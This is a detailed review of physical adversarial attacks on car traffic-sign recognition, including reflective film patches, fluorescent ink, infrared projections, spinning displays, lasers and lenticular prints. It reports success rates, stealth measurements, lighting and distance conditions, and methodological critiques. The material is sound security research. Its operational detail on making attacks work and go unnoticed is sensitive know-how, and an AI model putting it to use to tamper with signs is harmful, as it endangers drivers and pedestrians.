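Printed attacks on speed limit signs have also succeeded in other studies. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* described printed speed limit signs, designed without access to the car's software, that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. In November 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported a 97% success rate on two production cars on a sunny afternoon. Its attack made the cars display a sign that was not there, either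 a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning. The researchers drove past ten times in each scenario and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The result shows that speed limit recognition in production cars is not generally immune to printed attacks, but it does not show that a sticker could hide a real limit, because a single reading is enough to make a false sign appear.

Wang and colleagues informed the companies concerned before publishing and kept the affected manufacturers anonymous. Tsuruoka and colleagues name both cars but do not mention reporting their findings to Toyota or Nissan, or receiving a reply. Neither manufacturer appears to have responded publicly, and no other group appears to have published a repeat of the drives by October 2026.

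## Whether people notice the patches

A reflective patch can mislead cars only while it stays on the sign, so the attack depends on people not noticing the patch or seeing no reason to report it. In the 2024 pilot, Tsuruoka and colleagues claimed that the patch would be stealthy by day and, to pedestrians and other vehicles, even at night. They planned to measure how often people noticed something different about the signs in videos of real drives. For the 2025 paper, they asked people to rate still images instead.

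### Sixty images of a stop sign

Tsuruoka and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant looked at 60 images of a stop sign on a computer screen and responded to the statement "This traffic sign appears natural" on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so a low score means the sign looked natural. The team kept the responses of 37 people after an attention check.

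The images showed five versions of the sign, one unaltered, two with different reflective patches, and two with different printed sticker attacks copied from Eykholt and colleagues. Each version appeared by day and at night, at 10, 15 and 20 metres, from a driver's position 2 metres to the left of the sign and a pedestrian's position half a metre to its right. The table gives the average scores, with the day and night columns calculated from the published scores for single images.

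| Stop sign | All images | Day | Night | Driver's position, 20 m, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.81 | 1.85 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| Reflective patch for the single-stage system | 1.94 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 2.21 |
| Reflective patch for the two-stage system | 2.04 | 1.94 | 2.14 | 2.82 |
| Printed stickers, first design | 3.69 | 3.96 | 3.43 | 1.94 |
| Printed stickers, second design | 4.19 | 4.11 | 4.26 | 3.97 |

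By day, participants rated the patched signs almost the same as the bare one, with differences of 0.02 and 0.09 points. At night the differences grew to about 0.25 and 0.37. This is consistent with the film blending in until a headlamp lights it. Both patches still looked far more natural on average than the printed stickers.

The last column shows the one view in which a printed attack did better than the reflective patches. Tsuruoka and colleagues explain that the stickers were nearly invisible at 20 metres, while the bright film still stood out. For a driver at night, the two-stage patch's score rose from 1.94 at 10 metres to 2.18 at 15 and 2.82 at 20, while the bare sign's score hardly changed. The study included no images from farther away, so it does not cover the distances beyond 35 metres at which the attack on the stop sign worked best in the driving tests. At those distances the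 patch might be even more conspicuous, or too small for a person to make out.

Each combination of sign, light, position and distance had only one image, so an oddity in that image could explain a surprising score. The first sticker design scored 3.65 from the driver's position at 15 metres at night and 1.94 at 20 metres, but 3.82 from the pedestrian's position at 20 metres. The extra five metres seem unlikely to explain the whole drop.

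### How much the ratings can bear

According to the paper's abstract, the reflective patch is at least 1.9 times as stealthy as earlier patches, a figure Tsuruoka and colleagues had already reported at the Japanese conference in October 2024. The figure matches 3.69 divided by 1.94, the better of the two reflective scores. With the other reflective patch, the ratio is 1.8. Neither ratio means much, because the scale starts at 1 only by convention. If the same five answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the first ratio would be 2.9.

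The attention check is a more serious problem. The team showed participants an unaltered sign, asked them to identify its unnatural elements, and excluded anyone who answered incorrectly. The correct answer was presumably that there were none. Some of the 13 people excluded may have been careless, but others may have been quick to find something odd about a sign, and they are the people most likely to notice a patch. Excluding them could have lowered the scores of the patched signs. An unrelated attention check would have avoided this.

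The number of raters is also unclear. Every published score for a single image fits an average over 34 people, and several can't be averages over 37. For example, a score of 1.91 is 65 divided by 34, while the nearest possible values with 37 raters are 1.89 and 1.92. Three more responses may be missing without explanation, which would make the study slightly smaller than stated but change the averages little.

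The team published only averages, which also don't show how many people objected to a sign. The score of 2.82 could mean that everyone found the patched sign about one point less natural than the bare one, or that eleven of 34 people gave it a 5 and the rest saw nothing wrong. The second case would be much worse for an attacker, because it takes only one person to report a sign. If each passer-by independently had a 1% chance of noticing a patch, the chance that at least one of 300 would notice it would be 95%.

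Participants also saw the reflective patches among 24 images of signs with obvious stickers, which may have made a plain rectangle in the sign's own colour look harmless by comparison. All the images showed stop signs, so nobody rated the patches on the 65 mph sign, where the attack was most reliable on the road, or on the Japanese 30 km/h sign, the one that misled production cars.

### Two measures of image similarity

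The team also compared images of the altered signs with an image of the bare sign by computer. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both images and multiplies three comparisons at each position:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)] × [(σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)]

The first factor compares the average brightness μ in the two windows, and the second compares the contrast, measured by the standard deviation σ. The third uses the covariance σ₁₂ to check whether light and dark pixels fall in the same places. The constants C prevent division by zero. The overall score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

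The brightness factor in structural similarity depends almost entirely on the relative change in brightness, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) points out. The factor would be about 0.92 if an image recorded a patch as 1.5 times as bright as the original surface, and about 0.32 if it recorded the patch as six times as bright.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) feeds two images into a neural network trained to recognise objects, measures how much the network's responses differ in several layers, and adds up the differences using weights fitted to human judgments. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected these judgments by showing people a small piece of a photograph and two distorted copies, and asking which copy was closer to the original. LPIPS agreed with people much better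 than SSIM did. LPIPS is normally a distance, with 0 for identical images, but Tsuruoka and colleagues reversed it so that 1 means identical.

| Stop sign | SSIM | LPIPS, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reflective patch for the single-stage system | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Reflective patch for the two-stage system | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Printed stickers, first design | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Printed stickers, second design | 0.50 | 0.76 |

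By both measures, the reflective patches are closer to the bare sign than the stickers are. The advantage is smaller on SSIM than on LPIPS, and the smallest SSIM gap is 0.09, slightly less than the "at least 0.1" that the paper claims. The paper gives one score per attack, not separate scores for day and night, so the table cannot show how much a headlamp changes the result.

The SSIM scores are also suspiciously low for patches of this size. The larger patch covers at most 18.75% of the rectangle around the sign. If the similarity were zero under the patch and perfect elsewhere, the average over that rectangle would be about 0.81, or slightly less because some of the windows SSIM compares would overlap the patch's edge. The measured score is 0.60. The smaller patch covers at most 12.5% but scores 0.59. Much of the loss must therefore come from differences outside the patches, such as a small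 camera shift, a change in the light or image noise, which lower SSIM but which a person would hardly notice.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that the index can also give counterintuitive results in dark images, so it is a doubtful guide to how a sign looks at night. LPIPS has a different limitation. Zhang and colleagues had people compare image pieces of only 64 by 64 pixels so that they would judge fine visual detail more than meaning. Someone looking at a stop sign, however, knows what it should look like. Changing one letter of "STOP" would alter few pixels but be obvious to anyone who can read.

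Both measures need a clean image for comparison, which people on the road do not have. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing software that detects AI-generated images, uses the same two measures. It treats a good score only as evidence of low measured distortion and explicitly does not call its altered images imperceptible on that basis.

### Looking natural and going unnoticed

A person can notice a patch and still consider the sign natural, for example by mistaking the film for a repair. That may be enough for an attacker. Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues rely on this in *Artistic Adversarial Examples*, where the patches resemble ordinary street graffiti and few people would suspect they are meant to disrupt sign recognition. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* likewise defines stealth as the share of people who think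 an image is likely to appear in daily life. Neither approach requires people to overlook the alteration, but a road crew might remove graffiti whatever its purpose.

Such differences in definition are common in this field. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 whose inventors called them natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 papers had no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it with people. The reflective patch study is unusually thorough by comparison.

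Li and colleagues also had 126 people rate 2,688 simulated images of cars, some with attack patterns painted on them, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Even the most natural attack scored 2.77 out of 5, compared with 3.93 for clean cars (higher is more natural). The ranking of two attacks could reverse when the distance or viewing angle changed, much as it did for the reflective patch and the stickers at 20 metres. Attacks generally looked more natural from farther away, but the opposite was true of the reflective patches seen by a driver at night.

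Comparing a patched sign only with a perfect one leaves out the dents, fading and old stickers on real signs. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) made a better comparison in its study of traffic cones with altered shapes. Participants chose which of four cones looked most anomalous, and two of the four were ordinary broken cones. The altered cone aroused less suspicion than some of the broken ones. A similar test with worn stop signs would show whether a reflective patch stands out from normal damage.

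How people respond to an alteration also matters. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) judged how visible its patches were by takeover rate, which is how often people would take control from the car. The rate for physical patches was 80%, and the researchers concluded that these patches were not stealthy. A naturalness score for a stop sign cannot be converted into a takeover rate.

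### Who sees the returned light

At night, the patch lights up clearly only for people inside the narrow cone of light that the film reflects back toward the headlamp. *Performance of retroreflective road equipment* (2012) gives an example in which this cone extends 2 to 3 degrees to each side of the headlamp.

The table assumes that the driver's eyes are 70 cm from the nearer headlamp and that a pedestrian stands level with the car, 5 metres to the side of the lamp.

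| Car's distance from the sign | Angle for the driver | Angle for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.8° | 5.7° |
| 35 m | 1.1° | 8.1° |
| 20 m | 2.0° | 14° |
| 10 m | 4.0° | 27° |

The driver stays inside a cone of this width until the car is somewhere between 20 and 13 metres from the sign. To look bright to the camera and dark to the driver, a film would need to reflect light differently towards two points less than a metre apart. The angles may also explain why the two-stage patch looked less natural at 20 metres than at 10, since the driver leaves the brightest part of the cone as the car gets closer.

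The pedestrian is outside the cone at all four distances and sees little of the returned light. The exact amount is hard to look up because ASTM International describes its standard test as useful only for observation angles up to 2 degrees. The angle also depends on where the pedestrian stands. Suppose a sign is 3 metres to the right of the lamp's path and someone is on the pavement directly in front of it. Their observation angle is 4.3 degrees when the car is 40 metres from the sign, but only 1.7 degrees when it is 100 metres away. That person could briefly see the patch glow, although the headlamp puts only about a sixth as much light on the sign from 100 metres as from 40.

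The user study does not settle what pedestrians see, partly because Tsuruoka and colleagues do not say where the headlamp was. If it was at the driver's position, the pedestrian's position was 7 to 14 degrees away from it, and the patches should have looked much as they do without headlights. But at night the pedestrian images of the patched signs scored 0.31 and 0.24 points worse than those of the bare sign. The headlamp may have moved with the camera, in which case the images showed a glow that a real pedestrian would not see. The difference could also be due to chance.

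Hiding the glow from pedestrians is of limited use if every driver who passes after dark lights up the patch with their headlights. Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that the patches seem natural because drivers are used to bright signs. That familiarity probably does help, but drivers are used to the whole sign shining evenly, and a single bright rectangle is less familiar.

A screen also shows the patch differently from how a driver would see it. Strong reflections from red film turned white in the team's camera measurements because the pixels saturated. The human eye can see a much wider range of brightness, so a driver would probably see a brighter red area on a red sign. That would be less conspicuous than a white area, so the night images may have made the patch more noticeable than it is on the road. But a screen cannot reproduce the dazzle of a bright spot on a dark road.

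### Measuring detection on the road

The participants sat at a computer and knew they were judging signs, so they probably looked more carefully than a driver who has other things to watch. At 50 km/h, a driver goes from 50 to 15 metres from the sign in 2.5 seconds. But an inspector can stop, walk up to the sign and touch the edge of the film, which no participant could do. In practice, people could therefore find patches more or less often than the ratings suggest.

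A field study would need participants who do not know what it is about. They could drive or walk past signs on a closed road, where a misread sign endangers nobody, and afterwards report anything wrong with the signs. Some signs would carry a patch, some would be clean, and others would have ordinary wear. The researchers would compare how many people report the patched signs with how many report the worn ones. A patch that 30% of people reported would be well hidden among normal damage if 28% reported a faded sign, but not if only 2% did.

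The study would have to be much larger than the survey to detect rare sightings. If none of 34 people noticed a patch, the true rate could still be as high as 8%. The study would also need to cover distances of 50 metres or less, with several headlamps and with drivers at different heights above them.

A method FHWA used to study overhead signs could help explain the results. Researchers gradually raised the headlight illumination until drivers aged 55 and over could read the message correctly. The same procedure could measure how bright a patch must be before a driver notices it. Comparing that with the brightness at which a recogniser fails would show whether a patch can fool the recogniser without drivers noticing. A separate trial would be needed to test whether trained inspectors notice patches by day and up close. The most important figure for an attacker is how many days a patch would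 stay up before someone reported it and a crew removed it. None of the studies discussed here measured this for any kind of patch on a traffic sign.

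## Experiments with other attacks that depend on light or angle

Several other attacks on sign recognition work only under a certain kind of light or from a certain direction. They are useful comparisons for the reflective patch because they share some of its properties but use no retroreflective film. If one of them also weakens in daylight or at close range, the film is probably not the only reason the patch weakens under those conditions.

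### Lenses, mirrors and lasers

In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a sign that shows the driver one picture and the camera another. The sign is a lenticular print, with thin strips of two pictures beneath a sheet of narrow lenses. The lenses send the light from each picture in a different direction, so the picture that appears depends on the viewing angle. The print works in ordinary light without a lamp.

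Its weakness is that the driver and the camera see the sign from nearly the same direction. Suppose the sign is 2 metres above the road, the camera 1.5 metres and the driver's eyes 1.2 metres. From 50 metres away, the camera is 0.6 degrees below the sign's horizontal and the eyes are 0.9 degrees below it. A print that switched pictures at 0.75 degrees would show the camera one picture and the driver another. But both angles grow as the car approaches, and within 38 metres of the sign the camera would see the same ordinary sign as the driver.

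*RFLA* (2023) describes the Reflected Light Attack, which uses a mirror to throw sunlight or torchlight onto an object through a coloured sheet and a cut-out shape. The paper reports success rates above 99% in digital tests and also includes physical tests. The object scatters the coloured light in many directions, so the camera can be almost anywhere in front of it, but people there can see the shape too. Sunlight is also hard to keep on target, because the sun's direction changes by up to 15 degrees an hour and the beam from a fixed mirror turns with it. At that rate, the shape would move about 2 cm a minute on an object 5 metres away.

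People cannot see infrared light, but image sensors respond to wavelengths slightly longer than visible light unless a filter blocks them. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at a sign, and its reflection appeared as a bright spot to cameras without such a filter. They reported success rates of up to 100% in stationary indoor tests and at least 80.5% outdoors from a moving vehicle. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* notes that a laser can be a safety hazard, and that a spot can be varied in so few ways that the attacker can cause an error but cannot choose which wrong label the system gives.

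### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink absorbs ultraviolet light and emits visible light of a longer wavelength. In *The Fluorescent Veil*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2025) used ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp shines on it. The attacker applies the ink in advance and switches on the lamp when the target car approaches. The ultraviolet beam is invisible, but a driver can see the ink glow while the lamp is on.

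*ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the experiments in detail. The team recorded signs with the cameras of a Tesla Model Y on a closed road, then ran the video through their own recognition models on a computer. They did not use the Tesla's sign recognition. They tried to make a detector report a stop sign where there was only a blank sign, to hide a real sign from it, and to make a classifier mislabel a real sign. The table gives the share of frames in which each attack succeeded, based on roughly 4,000 frames per light level.

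| Surrounding light | False stop sign, YOLOv3 | Sign hidden, YOLOv3 | Sign mislabelled, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.3% | 91.6% | 100% |
| 500 lux | 98.7% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.2% | 69.2% | 94.3% |
| 2,000 lux | 94.1% | 53.8% | 90.6% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.6% | 31.5% | 84.1% |

Both versions of the work give a headline success rate of 98.31% in low light. This is the lowest rate in the detailed results for false stop signs and mislabelling at 200 lux. It excludes attacks that hide real signs, which succeeded in 87.8% of frames against Faster R-CNN at the same light level. At 3,000 lux, the same ink still produced false signs in nine frames out of ten but hid real ones in less than a third.

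The hiding results weaken as daylight increases, much as those of the reflective stop-sign attack did. In both cases a fixed amount of added light competes with increasing ambient light, so the film does not cause this weakness. The reflective patch still worked on the speed limit sign at 4,000 lux, but that may be partly because the film itself is dark.

An attacker using the ink controls the lamp, while one using film has to rely on the headlamps of the victim's car. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the ink attack's success rate exceeded 97% against every model with the strongest lamp, but fell to 77% against one classifier with the weakest.

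The lamp is also the ink's main practical weakness, because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light. In the tests, the lamp stood 2 metres from the sign. The team suggest that an attacker could operate a roadside lamp remotely or shine one from a nearby car. To test whether the attack could target one vehicle among several, they lit the ink as the second one passed. This mostly worked but failed at first, when the car was still far away. In other tests, success against one classifier dropped to between 70% and 77% at the farthest distances, up to 20 metres. YOLOv3 detected the false stop sign in 98% of frames from a stationary car and in 83% at 15 km/h.

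The team claim success rates above 80% at night for hiding and mislabelling signs, but the lowest light level in their measurements is 200 lux, several times brighter than a typical lit street. On a dark road the glow would stand out more, but headlights would also brighten the sign's retroreflective sheeting, and none of the listed measurements isolates that effect. The transparent ink's marks also became slightly more visible over five days, although the team say that people in passing vehicles would not notice them.

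### Infrared patterns projected onto a sign

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a team at Ruhr University Bochum replaced the laser with an ordinary infrared lamp. The lamp shines through a transparent sheet printed with dark squares, which cast a pattern of shadows on the sign. A camera without an infrared filter records a colour shift wherever the infrared light lands and the normal colour in the shadows. Because there are many squares to arrange, an attacker can aim for a particular wrong label.

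The same paper models the change in each colour channel c as

IR_c = VIS_c + ρ_c · VIS_r

VIS_c is the channel's value under visible light, VIS_r is the red channel's value, and ρ_c is a factor measured from photographs of a sign with and without the lamp. If a pixel has a red value of 120 and the factor for red is 0.8, the lamp raises the value to 216. In brighter surroundings the factor might be only 0.1, which would raise the value to 132. The shadowed squares stay at 120 in both cases, so the contrast falls from 96 steps to 12.

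In simulated attacks meant to get a priority road sign misread as one of several chosen signs, the success rate fell from 95% at 2,000 lux to 79% at 3,000, 38% at 4,000 and 20% at 5,000. The Bochum team also checked their model of the light against photographs of signs under a real infrared lamp. The attacks succeeded every time on the photographs and 88% to 94% of the time on the simulated images, so the model slightly understated the effect.

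For the physical tests, the team put the lamp 2 metres from the sign and tried ten patterns for each of five goals:

| Goal | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a speed limit as the lowest one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read a speed limit as the highest one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Read a stop sign as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
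| Read any sign as a different one | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first two columns show percentages of patterns, so 80% means eight out of ten. The last two show percentages of frames from a camera at the rear-view mirror, starting 30 metres from the sign. The 99.4% matches a video of 163 frames in which all but one gave a false reading. This consistency would matter in a car that stores the signs it reads.

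The stationary tests include a control that the reflective patch tests lack. The team lit the sign with the infrared lamp but no pattern, and the classifier still read it correctly, so the errors came from the pattern and not from the extra light alone. A comparable control for reflective patches would put a patch in a poor position under the same headlamp. The random patches in the Blender simulation come close to that, but nobody photographed such patches on a real sign.

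All these tests were run at about 1,000 lux, which is far below full daylight. An earlier, weaker lamp had worked only up to 300 lux. Results also varied with the camera's direction. Among positions 4 to 9 metres from the sign, most success rates were above 90%, but the rate for one attack goal fell to 50% at one position and 60% at another. The team attribute the first drop to a weaker reflection towards the camera and the second to glare from the infrared lamp. An attack using reflected infrared light can therefore work less well from some angles, even without retroreflective film on the sign.

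### A spinning display

Kühr and colleagues put the infrared source on the sign itself. Their persistence-of-vision display has two blades carrying infrared lights, and a motor spins the blades fast enough for the lights to merge into a disc. The attacker can switch the lights on remotely and change the pattern. The spinning blades are hard to see when the lights are off.

A camera records the whole pattern only if its exposure lasts at least one turn of the blades, which takes 20 milliseconds at 50 turns a second. Cameras use much shorter exposures in bright daylight, so the team limit the attack to dawn, dusk and night. The reflective patch is also mainly a threat in dim light, but the reason is its low contrast by day.

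The team filmed the display for 30 seconds at each distance and counted the misclassified frames. In the first tests, with a 30 cm display on a stop sign, the classifier ResNet-50 misclassified at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. A second classifier, ConvNeXt small, misclassified between 41% and 100%, depending on the distance and pattern. With the lights off, both models classified the sign correctly in every image.

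They then tested ten more models on the same recordings, bringing the total to twelve. When the display showed a full circle on the stop sign, none of the ten failed in more than 9% of frames at 5 metres. At 20 metres, eight failed in every frame, though one of those eight also had trouble with the sign when the display was off. Faster R-CNN did not fail on the full circle at any distance.

In a car park, the team drove towards a 30 km/h sign with a 15 cm display at up to 10 km/h, starting from 30 metres. Success rates for seven models over five drives ranged from 23% to 98%. For ResNet-50 alone, they ranged from 28% to 64%, although the set-up did not change. Because repeated drives varied this much, chance could plausibly explain much of the unevenness in the reflective patch's road results, which also come from five drives per speed.

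In a version with coloured visible lights, blue, cyan and magenta circles on the stop sign succeeded in every frame at all four distances, but a red circle never succeeded at 5 metres. That fits the role of saturation in the reflective attack, where a red patch on a red sign turns yellow or white in the camera's image. The patch might have much less effect if the camera recorded it as a brighter red.

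### Infrared attacks under headlights

Both infrared teams tested whether a car's headlights would wash out their patterns. The Bochum team found no significant effect between 4 and 9 metres. They attribute this to a regulation that limits the light from dipped headlights on a sign 2 metres high to about 22 lux at 9 metres, far less than 1,000 lux of surrounding light.

That explanation would be enough for a matte sign, but real sheeting concentrates headlight back towards the car. White film with a retroreflection coefficient of 250 would turn 22 lux into a luminance of 5,500 cd/m², while matte white paint in 1,000 lux reaches only about 255 cd/m². The film would be dimmer than 5,500 cd/m² in the test, because a camera 85 cm from the headlamp has an observation angle of more than 5 degrees at 9 metres, and sheeting returns far less light at that angle. At 50 metres the angle is only 1 degree.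 The test therefore used distances at which a retroreflective sign interferes least, and its result may not hold farther away.

Kühr and colleagues tested from 5 to 20 metres at night, with two car headlamps adjusted to the same regulation. ResNet-50 failed in every frame. The results for ConvNeXt small on the stop sign were mixed:

| Pattern and light | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
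| Full circle, day | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full circle, night with headlights | 73.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two sectors, day | 91.3% | 77.8% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| Two sectors, night with headlights | 100% | 52.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |

The team say the camera could not capture the two sectors properly at 15 and 20 metres because the exposure was too short for the display's rotation. This is surprising, since cameras usually expose for longer in the dark. Light from the headlights, reflected by the sign, may have made the camera shorten its exposure. The fall from 97% to 0.2% shows how poorly a daytime result can predict a night-time one, even for the same model, sign and pattern.

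With the display off, the two models recognized both signs correctly in every night image. Headlights on a normal sign therefore caused no errors in this set-up, which makes it less likely that the failures seen with the reflective patch came from headlights alone.

### Effects of distance and viewing angle

The stop-sign version of the reflective patch worked best at long range, which fits the way its returned light weakens as the observation angle grows. But the spinning display, which produces its own light, also did much better from farther away. Even in a position that the simulation had marked as ineffective, a full circle on the display fooled ResNet-50 in all frames at 20 metres, compared with 1% at 5 metres. This is probably because a distant sign covers few pixels, so a bright spot hides much of the detail that the model uses. The same could apply to the reflective patch, so its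 weaker results at close range may come partly from the recogniser and not only from the optics.

Printed patches also lose their effect at an angle. In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied printed images, generated from text prompts, that detectors mistake for a stop sign. They generated 50 images for each of 15 prompts and simulated how each image looks from 180 angles. For most prompts, the detector's confidence was highest near the front and fell towards the sides. Adding a phrase to the prompt that asked for an image detectable from all directions made the results worse. The team instead used a detector's scores to train a new "word" for the image generator, which raised average effectiveness across angles by 59% in simulation and 82% in physical tests. These are relative gains, so they can be large even if the success rate is modest.

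The ink on such a patch looks the same from every angle, but perspective makes the image appear narrower from the side, and at 60 degrees it appears half as wide. But a sign 3 metres to the side of a car's path is only 11 degrees off-axis at 15 metres and appears 98% as wide as from the front. Perspective can therefore explain failures at steep angles but hardly any during a normal approach.

It also cannot explain why, in the trolley tests, moving the camera 25 cm from the headlamp weakened or stopped the stop-sign attack on the two-stage system. A printed patch, a fluorescent mark or an infrared display would look almost the same after such a small move. Of the weaknesses in the reflective patch results, this sensitivity to the distance between lamp and camera is most clearly due to the film.

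### Filters and a comparison

The attacks differ more clearly in whether an infrared-blocking filter stops them than in their success rates. Kühr and colleagues recorded their display with two versions of the same sensor, one with a filter and one without. The two main models failed on every image taken without the filter and read every image taken with it correctly. A filter does not stop attacks that use fluorescent ink or reflective film, because both send visible light to the camera.

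Researchers disagree about how many cars have such filters. Yuan and colleagues write that most commercial cameras have them, which makes infrared attacks easy to counter. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* claims that many modern cars, including the Tesla Model 3, lack them because filters cost money and reduce vision in low light. Both recent infrared studies used camera modules without a filter, and neither tested a production car's own sign recognition. The share of vehicles at risk will remain unknown until someone surveys the cameras in cars on the road.

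The headline rates do not show which attack is most dangerous, because the studies count different things. A rate of 100% can mean ten patterns out of ten in the Bochum study or every frame of a 30-second video in the display study. The lower rates for reflective film in production cars count whole drives, which is a much harder test. The studies also used different signs, models and distances. The table therefore compares what each attack needs and the conditions in which researchers tried it.

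| Attack | Trigger | What must be present | Who can see the effect | Light and angles tested | Stopped by an infrared filter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective film | The car's headlights | Only the film | Mainly people in that car | Up to 4,000 lux; camera up to 2° from the lamp on the trolley, probably more in cars | No |
| Fluorescent ink | Ultraviolet lamp | Ink, and a lamp near the sign | Anyone facing the sign while the lamp is on | 200 to 3,000 lux; views from −30° to 60° | No |
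| Projected infrared pattern | Infrared lamp | Lamp and printed sheet near the sign | Nobody without a camera | About 1,000 lux; views from 10° to 27° | Yes |
| Spinning infrared display | Remote switch | Motor, lights and power supply at the sign | Nobody without a camera, though the blades are visible up close | Indoor daytime light, and night with headlights; 5 to 20 m | Yes |
| Infrared laser | Laser beam | Laser within about 25 m | Nobody without a camera | Indoors, and outdoors from a moving vehicle | Yes |
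| Mirror-reflected light | Sun or torch | An aimed mirror | Anyone facing the object | Sunlight and torchlight | No |
| Lenticular print | Viewing angle | Only the print | Driver and camera see different pictures over part of the approach | Ordinary light; effect changes with angle | No |
| Printed patch | None | Only the patch | Anyone facing it | Simulated views across almost 180° | No |

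## Failures in ordinary night driving, glare and reflection

Poor light can make recognition systems miss signs that nobody has tampered with. It can also confuse other camera systems in cars. The most closely related large tests of reflective material with production cars involve pedestrians.

### Bare signs under headlights

The attack experiments recorded few errors on bare signs under headlights, except with the small detector in the pilot study. Together, the Yaris and the e-Note failed on 3 of their 40 approaches (7.5%) to a bare speed limit sign. Treating the drives as one sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%.

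The researchers chose the signs and places for these tests, so the results probably overstate how well the systems work. On an ordinary road, dirt, rain on the windscreen, oncoming headlights and a low sun would cause more errors.

High scores on public datasets don't prove that a model can read signs at night. Pavlitska and colleagues report that a neural network surpassed human results on GTSRB, the German dataset from 2011. Its images are already cropped to the sign and measure between 15 by 15 and 250 by 250 pixels, so a classifier doesn't have to find the sign on a dark street. A single average can also hide poor results in bad light. If 5% of the test images are dark and a model misreads half of those but only 0.5% of the others, its overall accuracy is still about 97%.

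### How poor light degrades the image

When the sun is low behind a sign, the side facing the driver is in shade. The windscreen and lens scatter some of the sunlight, adding a veil of brightness to the whole image. Suppose the white letters of a shaded stop sign have a luminance of 500 cd/m² and the red face 80 cd/m², so the letters are about six times as bright. A veil of 2,000 cd/m² raises these to 2,500 and 2,080, making the letters only 1.2 times as bright as the face.

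The sun also makes the camera admit less light. If the camera saturates at 10,000 cd/m² instead of 3,000, the difference between letters and face shrinks from 36 steps out of 255 to 11. Image noise can then hide much of the remaining difference.

At night the camera needs a longer exposure, which blurs the image more when the car is moving. Suppose a car with the camera from the Blender simulation is travelling at 50 km/h towards a 30-inch sign that is 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the camera's path. The sign then moves across the image at about 440 pixels per second. A 30-millisecond exposure smears it by 13 pixels, and a 5-millisecond exposure by about 2. A letter stroke 4 cm wide covers only 6 pixels at that distance, so the longer exposure could make the word on the sign hard to read.

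Sideways drift matters much less at 50 metres, where it blurs the sign by about one pixel in 30 milliseconds. But a bump that tilts the car at 5 degrees per second adds 6 pixels of blur at any distance, and at 50 metres the whole sign is only about 36 pixels wide.

Headlights can also make a sign too bright for the camera. Red Type XI film saturated Tsuruoka and colleagues' camera, so a stop sign faced entirely with that film would presumably have looked white under the same lamp, hiding its white letters. A shorter exposure would restore the letters and reduce the blur, but it would also darken everything that does not reflect the headlights.

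Researchers have imitated some of these effects in attacks. Pavlitska and colleagues list attacks that use shadows, artificial raindrops and a translucent patch on the camera lens. The shadow attack worked on real signs, while the raindrop attack was tested only digitally. The attackers queried the model to find shadow shapes that would fool it, so their success shows that harmful shadows exist but not how often a tree or lamp post would cast one.

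### Brightness in the training images

A recogniser can also fail because its training images do not resemble what the car's camera records. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found that average brightness is unevenly distributed across the images in GTSRB. They argue that this can make a detector reliant on a narrow range of exposures, so it performs worse when the lighting or the camera's automatic exposure changes.

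To reduce the mismatch, the team pasted GTSRB signs onto backgrounds recorded by a small research vehicle's camera. For each sign, they chose a background of similar average brightness. When they reused signs to fill out rare classes, they rescaled the signs' brightness to suit the new background.

The brightness matching prepares a detector for the light in which one camera recorded the backgrounds, but not necessarily for night, and the team discarded composites that were too dark. They report no results for a detector trained without the matching, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

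Engineers can also train recognisers on images whose brightness, saturation and hue have been varied at random. Pavlitska and colleagues describe such changes as a way for attackers to make patches work in different conditions. But darkening or brightening a whole daytime photograph imitates headlights poorly, because headlights make retroreflective sheeting shine while the matte surfaces around it stay dark. A realistic simulation has to treat each material separately.

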